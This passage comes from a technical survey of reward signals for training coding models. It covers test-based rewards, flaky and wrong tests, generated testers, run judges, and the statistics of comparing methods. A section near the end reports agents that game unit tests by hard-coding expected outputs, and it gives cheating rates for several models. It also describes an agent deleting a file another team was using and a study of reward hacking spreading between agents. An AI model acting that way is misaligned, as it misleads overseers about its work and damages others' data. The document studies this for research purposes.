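Oderinwale used these rules to score existing runs but did not train a model with them. Such training could go wrong because the scores were only weakly correlated with success. Across the nine agents with both figures, the rank correlation was about 0.12. Agentless, a fixed procedure that always locates the code, edits it and runs tests, had the highest average score, 0.600, and solved 40.7 percent of its issues. Claude 4 solved 59.0 percent, the most of any agent, but scored only 0.345.

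Agentless met the same conditions on every issue, so it scored 0.600 whether or not its patch worked. Claude 4 never got the points for testing after an edit, possibly because it ran tests through shell commands that the system classified as something else. If so, the rules measured how the agent issued its commands rather than whether it tested its work.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* shows even more clearly that an agent can routinely write tests that check very little. Before training, its agent reproduced the bug before editing in 94.4 percent of runs on SWE-bench Verified, yet its median test contained no assertions. Such a test can catch a crash but not a wrong value. Rewarding this agent for writing a test first would have changed almost nothing. After the agent learned to imitate better runs, it solved 35.2 percent of issues, up from 31.9, even though it reproduced the bug first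 slightly less often.

The agent reproduced the bug first much less often on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, it did so in 7.1 percent of runs before this training and 12.5 percent after, while its success rate rose from 2.3 to 15.7 percent. The agent also made fewer formatting errors and read more files, so these figures do not show how much reproducing the bug contributed to the higher success rate.

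Some habits are worth rewarding even if they don't help solve the task, because breaking them does damage. On a benchmark of shell tasks, Li and Shi penalized destructive commands such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, without a clear change in the already low success rate. But training must also reward completing the task. In a theorem-proving experiment, a model trained only with penalties for errors stopped making useful attempts in all three runs.

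### Grading tests by the mistakes they catch

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* rewards an agent for writing a test that detects wrong code, rather than for just writing a test. The agent makes six attempts per issue, each with a patch and a test. The system makes eight altered versions of each patch, some using fixed rules and some using a separate language model. It keeps the versions that fail the hidden tests and adds the failed patches from the other five attempts. It then runs the agent's test on all of these wrong patches. A patch counts as detected only if an assertion fails, so a crash does not count.

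The score for the test is

test score = share of wrong patches detected + 0.5 if it detects them all − penalty

The penalty is 0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 if the test rejects it when it is correct. The total reward for an attempt is

reward = 3 × correct patch + test score + 0.4 × edit location + 0.2 × reproducing first

The last two terms count only if the patch is correct or the test score is positive. Together, the extra terms can never make a wrong patch worth more than a correct one.

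Training also gives extra credit to the assertions that detect wrong patches. Each detected patch is worth one unit, leaving aside weights for different types of fault, and the assertions that detect it share that unit equally. The system then scales the totals to add up to 1. Here is the calculation for the corrected `longest_run` and three altered versions:

| Assertion | `best = 0` on line 2 | `best = cur` on line 7 | `return best` on line 10 | Share of credit |
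|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] gives 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| [5] gives 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| [1,1,1,2,2] gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| [] gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first two assertions detect the same mistake, so they share the credit for it. An agent therefore gains more by testing a new kind of input than by repeating a check. The bonus applies only to attempts with a positive advantage, and only if the patch is correct or the test detects every wrong patch.

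The second of these conditions does not always stop training from reinforcing a mistaken assertion when every patch in the group is wrong. Suppose an agent submits `best = 1` with the earlier test that expects 1 for an empty list. If the test detects all the other wrong patches, its score is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, while a test that detects nothing and accepts the same patch gets −0.5. A failed patch from another attempt would reveal the problem only if it passed the test, for example by making the same mistake.

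The researchers tried a variant that also penalizes assertions that reject correct patches, as this one would. With this variant, the tests accepted 84 percent of correct alternative patches, up from 78 percent. The share of issues solved barely changed, from 43.0 to 43.3 percent.

The main experiment trained the 30B model on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and evaluated it on the other 270. All the reinforcement learning runs in the table started from the same model. Precision is the share of accepted patches that were correct.

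| Reward | Issues solved (%) | Precision of the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 26.8 |
| Correct patch only | 39.6 | 28.5 |
| Correct patch and test score | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| The same, with equal credit for every assertion | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| The same, with credit assigned to assertions at random | 40.0 | 31.5 |
| Full method | 43.0 | 41.7 |

Rewarding correct patches alone produced more than half of the improvement in solved issues. The full method solved about nine more issues than training with only that reward, six of them after the researchers added credit for individual assertions. These differences are small for 270 issues, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between training runs.

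The evidence that the tests improved is stronger. With the full method, they accepted 12.6 percent of incorrect patches and 80 percent of correct ones, compared with 22 percent and 74 percent when only correct patches earned a reward. Judging from these rates, only about a tenth of the patches in the collection were correct, so precision was still low. The result for random credit suggests that it matters which assertions get the bonus.

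When the researchers stopped using altered, incorrect patches and rewarded tests only for self-consistency, the agent solved 38.1 percent of issues. This was only about four issues fewer than with no reward for tests. The comparison suggests that the incorrect patches were an important part of the reward. Under the full method, the median number of assertions per test rose from zero to 11.

The trained agent's tests worked less well on realistic mistakes. They rejected 91 percent of patches altered by the rules used in training, but 74 percent of wrong patches that other systems had written while trying to fix the bug. The second figure was 62 percent before reinforcement learning, so the agent had learned more than how to recognise the training alterations.

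### Judging the whole run

Where there are no reliable tests, a trained model can judge the run. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read an issue and everything the agent did, write an analysis, and decide whether the agent succeeded. They first trained it on about 10,000 analyses by GPT-5.5, which had compared successful and failed runs on the same issue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the model's verdict matched the test results and −1 otherwise.

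| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Successful runs recognised (%) | Failed runs recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57 | 85 | 0.3 |
| After learning from analyses | 66 | 67 | 62 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78 | 85 | 64 |

About 66 percent of the 43,445 test runs succeeded, so a judge that always answered yes would have been 66 percent accurate. Only the final model beat that baseline, by 12 points. On runs from R2E-Gym, one of the three task collections, the final model scored 62 percent, below the 68 percent that always answering yes would have scored.

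Because the judge was trained on test results, it may have learned to approve wrong patches that pass weak tests. It gives one verdict for the whole run. Its analysis may point to a mistake, but Hu and Chong have not yet checked whether these analyses are correct. They also leave its use as a training reward to future work. At its current accuracy, the judge would reward more than a third of failed runs, and a policy could learn to produce more failed runs of the kind it approves.

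An experiment by Li and Shi suggests that a highly accurate judge can still be a poor reward. In simulated customer service tasks, they compared a fixed rule for detecting violations with a judge based on the same model as the policy. The judge detected every violation, and 94 percent of those it flagged were real. Training with the rule reduced violations to 0.38 per attempt, compared with 0.94 for the judge. The policy trained with the judge completed no tasks, while the one trained with the rule completed a third on average. Results with the rule varied so much across its three training runs that probably only one succeeded.

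## How step labels fail when tests are few, wrong or flaky

Most step labels for code depend on running tests, so errors in the tests become errors in the labels. A false pass is a wrong program that passes the available tests, and a false fail is a correct program that fails them. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another, even when the code is the same.

If the test [1,2,3] is missing, `longest_run` passes the two remaining tests, [1,1,2] and [3,3,3]. The binary search that Dai and colleagues use then finds no failure point, so all ten lines get +1, including `best = 0` and the misplaced line 7. Mutation labels also miss the bug, because changing line 2 of the corrected function back to `best = 0` breaks neither test and so gets a positive label. EGCA never looks for a divergence, because the program does not fail.

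Separate tests for the `run_lengths` helper would still reveal the bug, since the helper fails on those two inputs as well.

### From a wrong result to a wrong label

Suppose a prefix cannot be completed correctly, but 2 percent of its completions pass the tests anyway. With K completions, the hard label is wrongly positive with probability 1 − 0.98^K. That is 15 percent for 8 completions, 33 percent for 20 and 87 percent for 100, so sampling more completions makes the hard label more likely to be wrong. The soft label averages 0.02 regardless of K.

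False fails have the opposite effect. Suppose the tests for `longest_run` import a helper called `run_lengths`, which the problem statement never mentions. Nearly every completion fails at the import, so the search gives −1 to every line, including the function header. These labels then train a scorer to rate correct code as bad. A plain outcome reward does less damage here, because with GRPO every program in the group gets 0 and the model does not change. This may partly explain why Dai and colleagues got a better policy after dropping problems where no program could be rescued, although many of those problems were probably just hard.

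Flakiness adds up over a large test suite. If each of 50 tests fails at random 0.5 percent of the time, a correct program fails at least one of them in 22 percent of runs (1 − 0.995^50). A soft label that should be 0.5 then averages 0.39. Hard labels are less sensitive, since one passing completion is enough for a positive label. For a prefix with a 5 percent success rate and 20 completions, the chance of getting one falls from 64 to 55 percent. A mutation label usually depends on one run, so 22 percent of harmless rewrites get a negative label.

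Flaky tests also make outcome rewards wrong. If all eight programs in a GRPO group are correct, the group should produce no update. With these tests, at least one program fails 87 percent of the time. When exactly one fails, its advantage is −2.65, and training discourages a correct program.

| Signal | Effect of false passes | Effect of false fails | Effect of flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Rewards wrong programs | Gives correct programs nothing | Ranks equally good programs at random |
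| Soft completion label | Too high | Too low | Too low |
| Hard completion label | Positive after a single false pass | Negative if every completion fails | Small, unless successes are rare |
| Mutation label | Harmful changes look harmless | Harmless changes look harmful | Harmless changes sometimes look harmful |
| Comparison with a reference run | Skips the faulty program | Looks for a fault in correct code | Sometimes looks for a fault in correct code |
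| Compiler messages and state prediction | None | None | None |

### How often the tests are wrong

In early benchmarks, many wrong programs passed the tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) checked by hand one passing program from their models for each of 50 problems per benchmark. They found that 60 percent were wrong on APPS and 30 percent on HumanEval. Generating extra tests for their own benchmark, CodeContests, reduced the rate from 62 to 4 percent. The models had made many attempts at each problem, which gives wrong programs more chances to pass, so the rates for single attempts by a strong model would be lower.

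In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used their EvalPlus system to give HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, which means that about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

In benchmarks built from real repositories, recent audits have mostly found false fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

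- **Overly strict tests (35.5 percent).** One task asks a diagram tool to read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so many valid solutions fail at the import.
- **Tests for unrequested features (18.8 percent).** In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.
- **Other problems (5.1 percent).**

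The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* used 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified for training, so its agent probably got no reward for some correct patches.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4 percent), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, found that 15 to 24 percent of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

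Tests with low coverage, which can cause false passes, were the main problem in only 4.1 percent of the tasks according to the agents and 9.4 percent according to the engineers. The true share could be higher, because a false pass looks like a success and a filter based on failed attempts is less likely to flag it.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent, but the agents judged only 72.6 percent of tasks not to be broken, so the top model must have passed some tasks judged broken. Weak tests and memorization could each explain part of this. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved a task whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not mention. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. In training, a test like this rewards a model for having memorized the original patch.

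These tests are strict because developers write them to check one particular change, after discussing it with colleagues, and have no reason to allow for other solutions.

### Flaky tests and reruns

A test may be flaky because it waits too briefly for a background task, relies on data that an earlier test left behind, contacts an unreliable server or uses random numbers. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, repeatedly ran about 876,000 tests from more than 22,000 projects and found 7,571 flaky ones, or 0.9 percent. Dependence on test order caused 59 percent of these, and problems with test infrastructure caused 28 percent. Most of the others involved networks or randomness.

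OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the environment, such as the operating system or the Python version. If training always uses the same faulty environment, these failures occur every time and behave like false fails. Training can also cause flakiness, since a correct but slow program may exceed its time limit only when many other programs are running on the same machine.

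The usual remedy is to rerun failing tests. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, describes an option that reports a failure only if a test fails three times in a row. In the example with 50 tests, this would reduce the chance of rejecting a correct program from 22 percent to less than one in 100,000. But it also gives faulty programs more chances to pass. A program with a timing bug that fails a test half the time would pass 87.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Reruns also don't help with failures that recur in every run.

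Google also quarantines tests that are too flaky, removing them from the set that decides whether a change is acceptable. In training, this can replace false fails with false passes. If the only flaky test for `longest_run` were the one with [1,2,3], quarantining it would make every line look correct again.

Flaky tests are also hard to identify in advance. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) ran the tests in their dataset twice to check for stability. If a test fails 0.5 percent of the time, two runs give different results only 1 percent of the time. Gruber and colleagues estimated that it would take an average of 170 reruns to be 95 percent confident that a passing test is not flaky. For training, it is more practical to remove the causes by fixing random seeds, blocking network access and starting each run from a clean state.

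### Generated tests can repeat the program's mistake

Language models can easily write extra tests, but they also have to work out the expected results. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that chose among its own programs using tests it had written. The model solved 26.0 percent of LiveCodeBench problems with one program and 29.1 percent when choosing among 32. At least one of the 32 programs was correct for 35.9 percent of the problems, so choosing with the tests achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

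A model can make the same mistake in a test as in a program. If it takes "run" to mean at least two equal items, it may write `longest_run` with `best = 0` and a test that expects 0 for [1,2,3]. The faulty program then passes and a correct one fails. An agent's reproduction test can go wrong in the same way. Writing the tests after seeing the program increases the risk, because the model may copy the expected values from what the code does.

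Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when generated tests can be trusted to rank programs. Let a be the share of tests that are correct, f the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and g the chance that it passes an incorrect test. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. On average, each test then gives the correct program a lead of

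μ = a(1 − f) − (1 − a)g

If μ is positive, the correct program almost certainly ranks higher once there are enough tests. In one of their experiments, f was 36.5 percent and g was 9.1 percent, so μ is positive as long as more than 12.5 percent of the tests are correct. Wrong tests do little harm here because wrong programs rarely produce the same wrong value.

This result holds only if the tests' errors are independent, which they aren't when the tests and the program are based on the same misunderstanding. If the tester makes the same mistake as `longest_run`, the tests are right for lists with repeated neighbours and wrong for nonempty lists without them. `longest_run` passes them all, so f and g are both 1 and μ is −(1 − a). The faulty program then scores higher than the correct one whenever any test is wrong, which becomes more likely as tests are added.

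### Training the tester along with the coder

Wang and colleagues trained one model to write both programs and tests, which produced the ReasonFlux-Coder models. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and the system runs every program on every test. Tests supplied with the training data determine which programs count as correct. The reward for a generated test is then

- the number of wrong programs it rejects, if every correct program passes it;
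- minus the number of wrong programs it accepts, if any correct program fails it.

Suppose five programs are wrong and four of them share `longest_run`'s bug. A test that expects 1 for [1,2,3] rejects those four and gets a reward of at least 4. A test that expects 0 rejects the correct programs and gets about −4. Rewarding any test that all correct programs pass is simpler but led to weaker tests, with f at 42.2 percent and g at 14.7 percent.

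For Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training raised the accuracy of the generated tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points. The share of problems solved with one program rose by 5.3 points, and the share solved by choosing among 16 programs with 16 generated tests rose by 9.0. Most of the improvement in selection therefore came from better programs.

Another experiment used tests generated by a trained 4-billion-parameter tester as the reward for a different model, which improved about as much as it did with the dataset's own tests. This is good evidence that generated tests can work as a training reward, but the tester had learned from trusted tests. If those trusted tests had omitted [1,2,3], `longest_run` would have counted as correct, and a generated test that exposed its bug would have counted as a mistake.

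*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward for tests and also adjusted the difficulty of the training problems. The table gives results on LiveBench, a general benchmark with coding problems.

| Training | Problems solved (%) | Correct tests (%) | Accuracy of the tests at judging programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| Coder only | 38.8 | 27.8 | 19.6 |
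| Coder and tester | 40.0 | 73.3 | 37.9 |
| Coder and tester, with adjusted problems | 43.2 | 78.9 | 48.5 |

The tests became much more accurate, but they were still a poor way to judge programs because a correct test can be too easy. Training the tester added only 1.2 points to the share of problems solved, and even less on LiveCodeBench (31.4 to 31.7 percent) and CodeContests (25.8 to 26.5 percent).

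### Harder tests and cheaper checks

In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tests that catch mutants, which are correct programs with a small fault added. A test earns a reward only if it catches a mutant that the earlier tests missed, and redundant tests incur a growing penalty. In one problem, a function decides whether rotating a list can sort it, and the mutant skips rotations by one position. Before training, the model's longer test inputs missed this fault, but the trained model caught it with [2,1].

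On HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests, the trained model's tests caught 74.0 percent of mutants, compared with 45.5 percent for CodeRM-8B, the model it started from. The gain in choosing correct programs was much smaller. The share of problems solved rose from 45.7 to 48.8 percent with ten candidates per problem (five more problems) and from 61.6 to 62.8 percent with 20 candidates (two more problems).

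Tests that catch more mutants are not always better for choosing programs. Tests from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, caught 58.7 percent of mutants but were less useful for choosing programs than those from CodeRM-8B. One reason may be that mutants have small faults, while a model's own wrong programs are often based on a misreading of the problem. Wrong expected values in the tests are another likely reason. The reference solution passed even the trained model's tests only 74.9 percent of the time, and other correct programs will usually fail a test that the reference fails.

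Checking whether a test catches mutants requires running it on many altered programs. To avoid this, Bruches and colleagues trained a model to assess tests without running them. It predicts whether a new test will run successfully, cover more code and catch more mutants. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.69 across the three predictions. On newer projects, the individual scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. A 22-billion-parameter version processed the data in under three hours, while running the tests took several days.

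The predictions can be far off for a particular test writer. The model predicted that 27 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests would be useful, but only 8 percent were. The model's training labels come from running tests on a project's existing code. If that code contained `longest_run`, a test expecting 0 for [1,2,3] would count as correct. Bruches and colleagues have not yet used the model as a reward in reinforcement learning.

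### Training without trusted tests

Xu and colleagues removed the need for expected results by measuring whether programs agree with each other. For each problem, the model writes ten test inputs and then 16 programs. The system finds the most common output for each input and scores each program by the share of inputs on which it gives that output.

This score is only moderately informative. Of the programs that agreed with the majority on every input, 44 percent were wrong for the 4-billion-parameter model and 52 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Of those that agreed on at most half of the inputs, more than 91 percent were wrong for each model.

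Xu and colleagues conclude that low agreement is a more reliable sign of failure than high agreement is of success. Much of this difference comes from the low starting success rate, since about 74 percent of the smaller model's programs were wrong. From that baseline, full agreement multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 3.6, and low agreement divides them by about 4. The two signals are similarly strong, but a model that rewards agreement still reinforces many wrong programs.

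Their method, ERPO, therefore does not update the model on the half of each group with the highest agreement, and mostly penalizes the rest. It also limits how random the model's choices can become. The next table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on LiveCodeBench problem statements without their hidden tests. The last column is the average across three other benchmarks.

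| Training | LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) | LiveCodeBench pass@16 (%) | Other benchmarks pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 13.8 |
| GRPO, public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 14.3 |
| GRPO, agreement | 27.8 | 30.9 | 13.3 |
| Penalties for low agreement only | 25.7 | 39.4 | 14.9 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 25.4 |

Rewarding agreement directly lowered pass@16, which suggests the model had settled on common answers, including wrong ones. ERPO did better than training on public tests, and its gains carried over to other benchmarks. But the penalty-only method also avoided rewarding agreement, and its pass@1 did not improve. ERPO's limit on randomness and its way of choosing which programs to penalize must therefore matter a good deal. Applying the same changes to training on public tests would show whether agreement is the better reward.

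ERPO is still vulnerable to shared mistakes. If 10 of 16 programs share the bug in `longest_run`, the most common output for [1,2,3] is 0. The six correct programs then get the lowest scores, and training makes the model less likely to write them.

### When the policy exploits the tests

A policy can also learn to produce false passes by cheating, for example with a line that returns 1 whenever the input is [1,2,3]. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that agents cheated on ordinary tasks at rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

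The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It covers more than exploiting unit tests, and in one scenario an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using. The rates therefore show that agents differ greatly in their tendency to cheat, but they do not measure how often an agent would game tests during training.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied test gaming more directly, in experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Rejection did not fully stop the spread, since 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt.

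Step labels based on the same tests cannot correct this behaviour. The policy usually writes the completions used for completion labels, so if it can cheat, it can appear to rescue any prefix. If 0.8 percent of completions cheat successfully, a hopeless prefix gets a positive hard label 15 percent of the time with 20 completions. If 8 percent do, the figure rises to 81 percent. As cheating becomes more common, nearly every prefix gets a positive label, and the labels no longer distinguish good code from bad.

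Mutation labels can even mark the cheating line as valuable. If a system uses the hard-coded version of `longest_run` as its reference solution, removing the special case makes the program fail the `[1,2,3]` test, so the system labels the removal as harmful. In a repair dialogue, the turn that adds the special case gets credit for the improvement. An outcome reward would also reinforce this program, but the step reward concentrates the reinforcement on the special case.

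If an honest program and a cheating one give the same result on every test, a reward based only on those results will be the same for both. Correcting the policy requires other evidence, such as the results of hidden tests. Label correction like FunPRM's would not help, because it treats the test results for finished programs as correct.

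## Do process rewards for code beat test-outcome rewards

Step scores are used to reward the policy during training, choose among finished programs, and guide the search for a program. Most experiments so far report a gain over a baseline without step scores, usually of one to three percentage points with models of about 7 billion parameters. But the process reward is rarely the only difference between the systems compared.

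### What a fair comparison holds constant

Both policies should start training from the same model and use the same problems, tests, algorithm and number of sampled programs. The comparison should also include the computation used to make the labels. Labelling one ten-line program with the binary search that Dai and colleagues used can take 80 completions, as many as five GRPO groups of 16. A baseline that used the same computation for extra programs or longer training might close some of the gap.

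When scorers choose among finished programs, they should all rank the same programs and have the same access to tests. Those tests must be separate from the ones that determine the final score. *Keep the Lineages Alive* points out that this separation is hard on the standard benchmarks, because the three tests in an MBPP prompt are also its grading tests, and HumanEval's examples also appear among its hidden tests.

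Zhang and colleagues compared FunPRM only with scoring methods that do not run code, and it beat them. That comparison makes sense for a user without tests, but it doesn't show whether FunPRM beats the tests themselves.

A search guided by step scores should be compared with a baseline that has the same total budget, counting generated tokens, scorer calls and program runs. A natural baseline uses that budget to generate independent programs and picks one using the same tests. Beating a single attempt does not show that the step scores helped, because the search also had a larger budget.

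The table lists the main comparisons. Gains are in percentage points.

| Use | Study and signal | Baseline | Gain | Main confound or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dai and colleagues, line scores | PPO with test rewards | 2.6 and 1.6 on LiveCodeBench | Labelling cost; value function with a head start |
| Training | Ye and colleagues, mutation labels | Outcome reward model | −1.4 on MBPP; 4.4 on APPS+ in a later version of the paper | Only 100 test problems on MBPP; weak baseline on APPS+ |
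| Training | Kumar and colleagues, comparison of runs | GRPO | 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.5 on MBPP | Constraints in the prompt; a stronger debugging model |
| Training | Nechnech and colleagues, function tests | Whole-program labels | 1.3 on hard BigCodeBench problems | Needs reference solutions; about two problems |
| Training | Liao and colleagues, credit for each turn | Final result for every turn | 4.3 on LiveCodeBench | Counts success in any of 40 programs |
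| Training | *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, test quality | Reward for correct patches | 3.4 on SWE-bench Verified | Extra test runs on altered patches |
| Training | Li and Shi, working habits | Hidden-test reward | About 0 | Policy too weak to fix the bugs |
| Selection | Wang and colleagues (MiPS), line scorer | Finished-program scorer | 1.0 on MBPP | Scoring rule apparently chosen on the test problems |
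| Selection | Zhang and colleagues (FunPRM), function scorer | Outcome reward model | 1.5 on LiveCodeBench | Special prompt; different scorer design |
| Search | Li and colleagues (CodePRM), plan scorer | RethinkMCTS | About 4 on average | Scores also chose which branches to explore |
| Search | Yu and colleagues (ORPS), criticism of each round | Best-of-N with self-written tests | 0.1 on average | The published 26.9 is over a single program, with the benchmark's tests |

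### How much of this could be chance

If a model solves a share p of n problems, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is 1.9 points for a score of 30 percent on the 612 LiveCodeBench problems that Dai and colleagues used, and 3.1 points for a score of 80 percent on HumanEval's 164 problems. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 2.6 and 4.4 points. The larger gain from line scores equals one standard error of the difference, and EGCA's gain on HumanEval is smaller than one.

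This overstates the uncertainty when both models attempt the same problems. Suppose one model alone solves a problems and the other alone solves b. The difference in their scores is (a − b)/n, with a standard error of

√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

*Keep the Lineages Alive* compares ways of generating text with diffusion language models. In one of its comparisons, on 482 MBPP problems, the new method solved 28 problems that the old one missed but failed on 17 that the old one solved. The gain is 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.4, which would be 3.1 if the scores were treated as independent. Even with the smaller standard error, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.4 to 5.0 and includes zero.

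Sampling several programs per problem removes some of the remaining random variation. Dai and colleagues sampled ten, but at a low temperature, so the programs were probably similar and the benefit was probably small.

HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench each contain fewer than 2,000 problems, which is too few to detect small gains reliably. If two policies disagree on 10 percent of problems, a comparison needs about 2,000 problems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point gain at the usual 5 percent significance level.

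These calculations also leave out variation between training runs, which most of the training studies in the table do not report. The many small positive results are some evidence for process rewards, since chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains. But researchers are less likely to publish a method that loses to its baseline, so the published results probably overstate the benefit.

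### Negative results inside the positive papers

Some of the papers contain less favourable results. In the small experiment with a 770-million-parameter model, Ye and colleagues found that their PRM scored below one outcome reward model on pass@1. They had expected process supervision to help most on complex tasks, so they also grouped the problems by the length of the standard solution:

| Solution length | Outcome model, pass@1 | PRM, pass@1 | Outcome model, pass@80 | PRM, pass@80 |
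|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 27.8 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| Medium | 15.5 | 14.5 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| Long | 6.6 | 5.7 | 51.2 | 59.6 |

The outcome model did better at every problem length with one attempt, but the PRM did better at every length with 80 attempts, and its lead was larger on medium and long problems. The PRM-trained policy's programs are more varied, which helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct one later.

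The PRM also scored 18.7 percent overall on pass@1, slightly higher than three other outcome-based methods, which scored 18.1 to 18.5 percent. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison is difficult because the PRM and the compiler-based outcome models had different training data.

Kumar and colleagues report that two finer-grained signals did worse than plain GRPO. With a teacher model's ratings as a dense reward, the policy solved 76.3 percent of HumanEval, compared with 79.0 for GRPO and 78.6 before training. RLTF, which penalizes the line named in an error message, scored 77.9 percent on HumanEval and 64.5 on MBPP, both below the starting model, which scored 65.4 on MBPP. More detailed feedback evidently helps only if it is accurate enough.

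### Partial credit as a cheaper alternative

If binary rewards fail mainly because they are too rare, the simplest fix is to reward the share of tests passed, which requires no step labels or second model. Li and colleagues tested this under unusually well-controlled conditions.

Training used 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, and testing used 403 others. Every run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem, and the policy learned only from programs it had just written. Most runs used GRPO. One pair of runs used RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average for the other 15 programs for the same problem and does not divide by the standard deviation.

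| Model and algorithm | Binary, pass@1 | Pass share, pass@1 | Binary, pass@16 | Pass share, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass-share rewards did not help. They led on pass@1 in only one of the four pairs, by 0.3 points, and trailed on pass@16 in all four. The evidence that they do harm is weaker. In the first pair, 15 test problems were solvable within 16 attempts only after training with binary rewards, and 8 only after training with pass-share rewards. Chance would produce such an imbalance about one time in five.

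Partial credit also did not make a new class of problems solvable. On the training set, both policies could solve 2,650 problems, neither could solve 774, and they differed on only 97. Pass-share rewards did speed up early learning, but much more with GRPO than with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies partial credit when few programs are fully correct.

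Two refinements made no real difference. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4 percent and a pass@16 of 55.3 percent. Using pass-share rewards for the first 256 updates and binary rewards afterwards produced a pass@1 of 40.6 percent and a pass@16 of 57.8 percent, almost identical to using binary rewards throughout.

To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed and obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model. They then made one small update with pass-share rewards and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solution. For a small step size η, this change is approximately

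Δ ≈ η × Σ Aᵢ (gᵢ · g\*)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of failed program i, gᵢ is the gradient of that program's log-probability, and g\* is the gradient for the correct solution. The product gᵢ · g\* is positive if making program i more likely also makes the correct solution more likely. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the update helps only if higher-scoring programs tend to have higher values of this product.

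The changes clustered around zero, and programs in the same group often pushed the update in opposite directions. Adding a rewritten correct solution to the group moved the update more clearly in the right direction under either reward.

Partial credit can favour the wrong program. For example, the version that counts the most common value passes more tests than `longest_run`, even though correcting it would require a new algorithm.

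Li and colleagues used a language model to estimate how common such cases are, then checked the estimate by repeating the analysis with other prompts and a second judge. The share of groups in which a wrong approach outscored the best near miss stayed between 29 and 37 percent. The share in which training would reinforce a wrong approach and discourage a near miss varied more, from 22 to 57 percent. Their headline figure, 225 of 392 groups, is at the top of that range.

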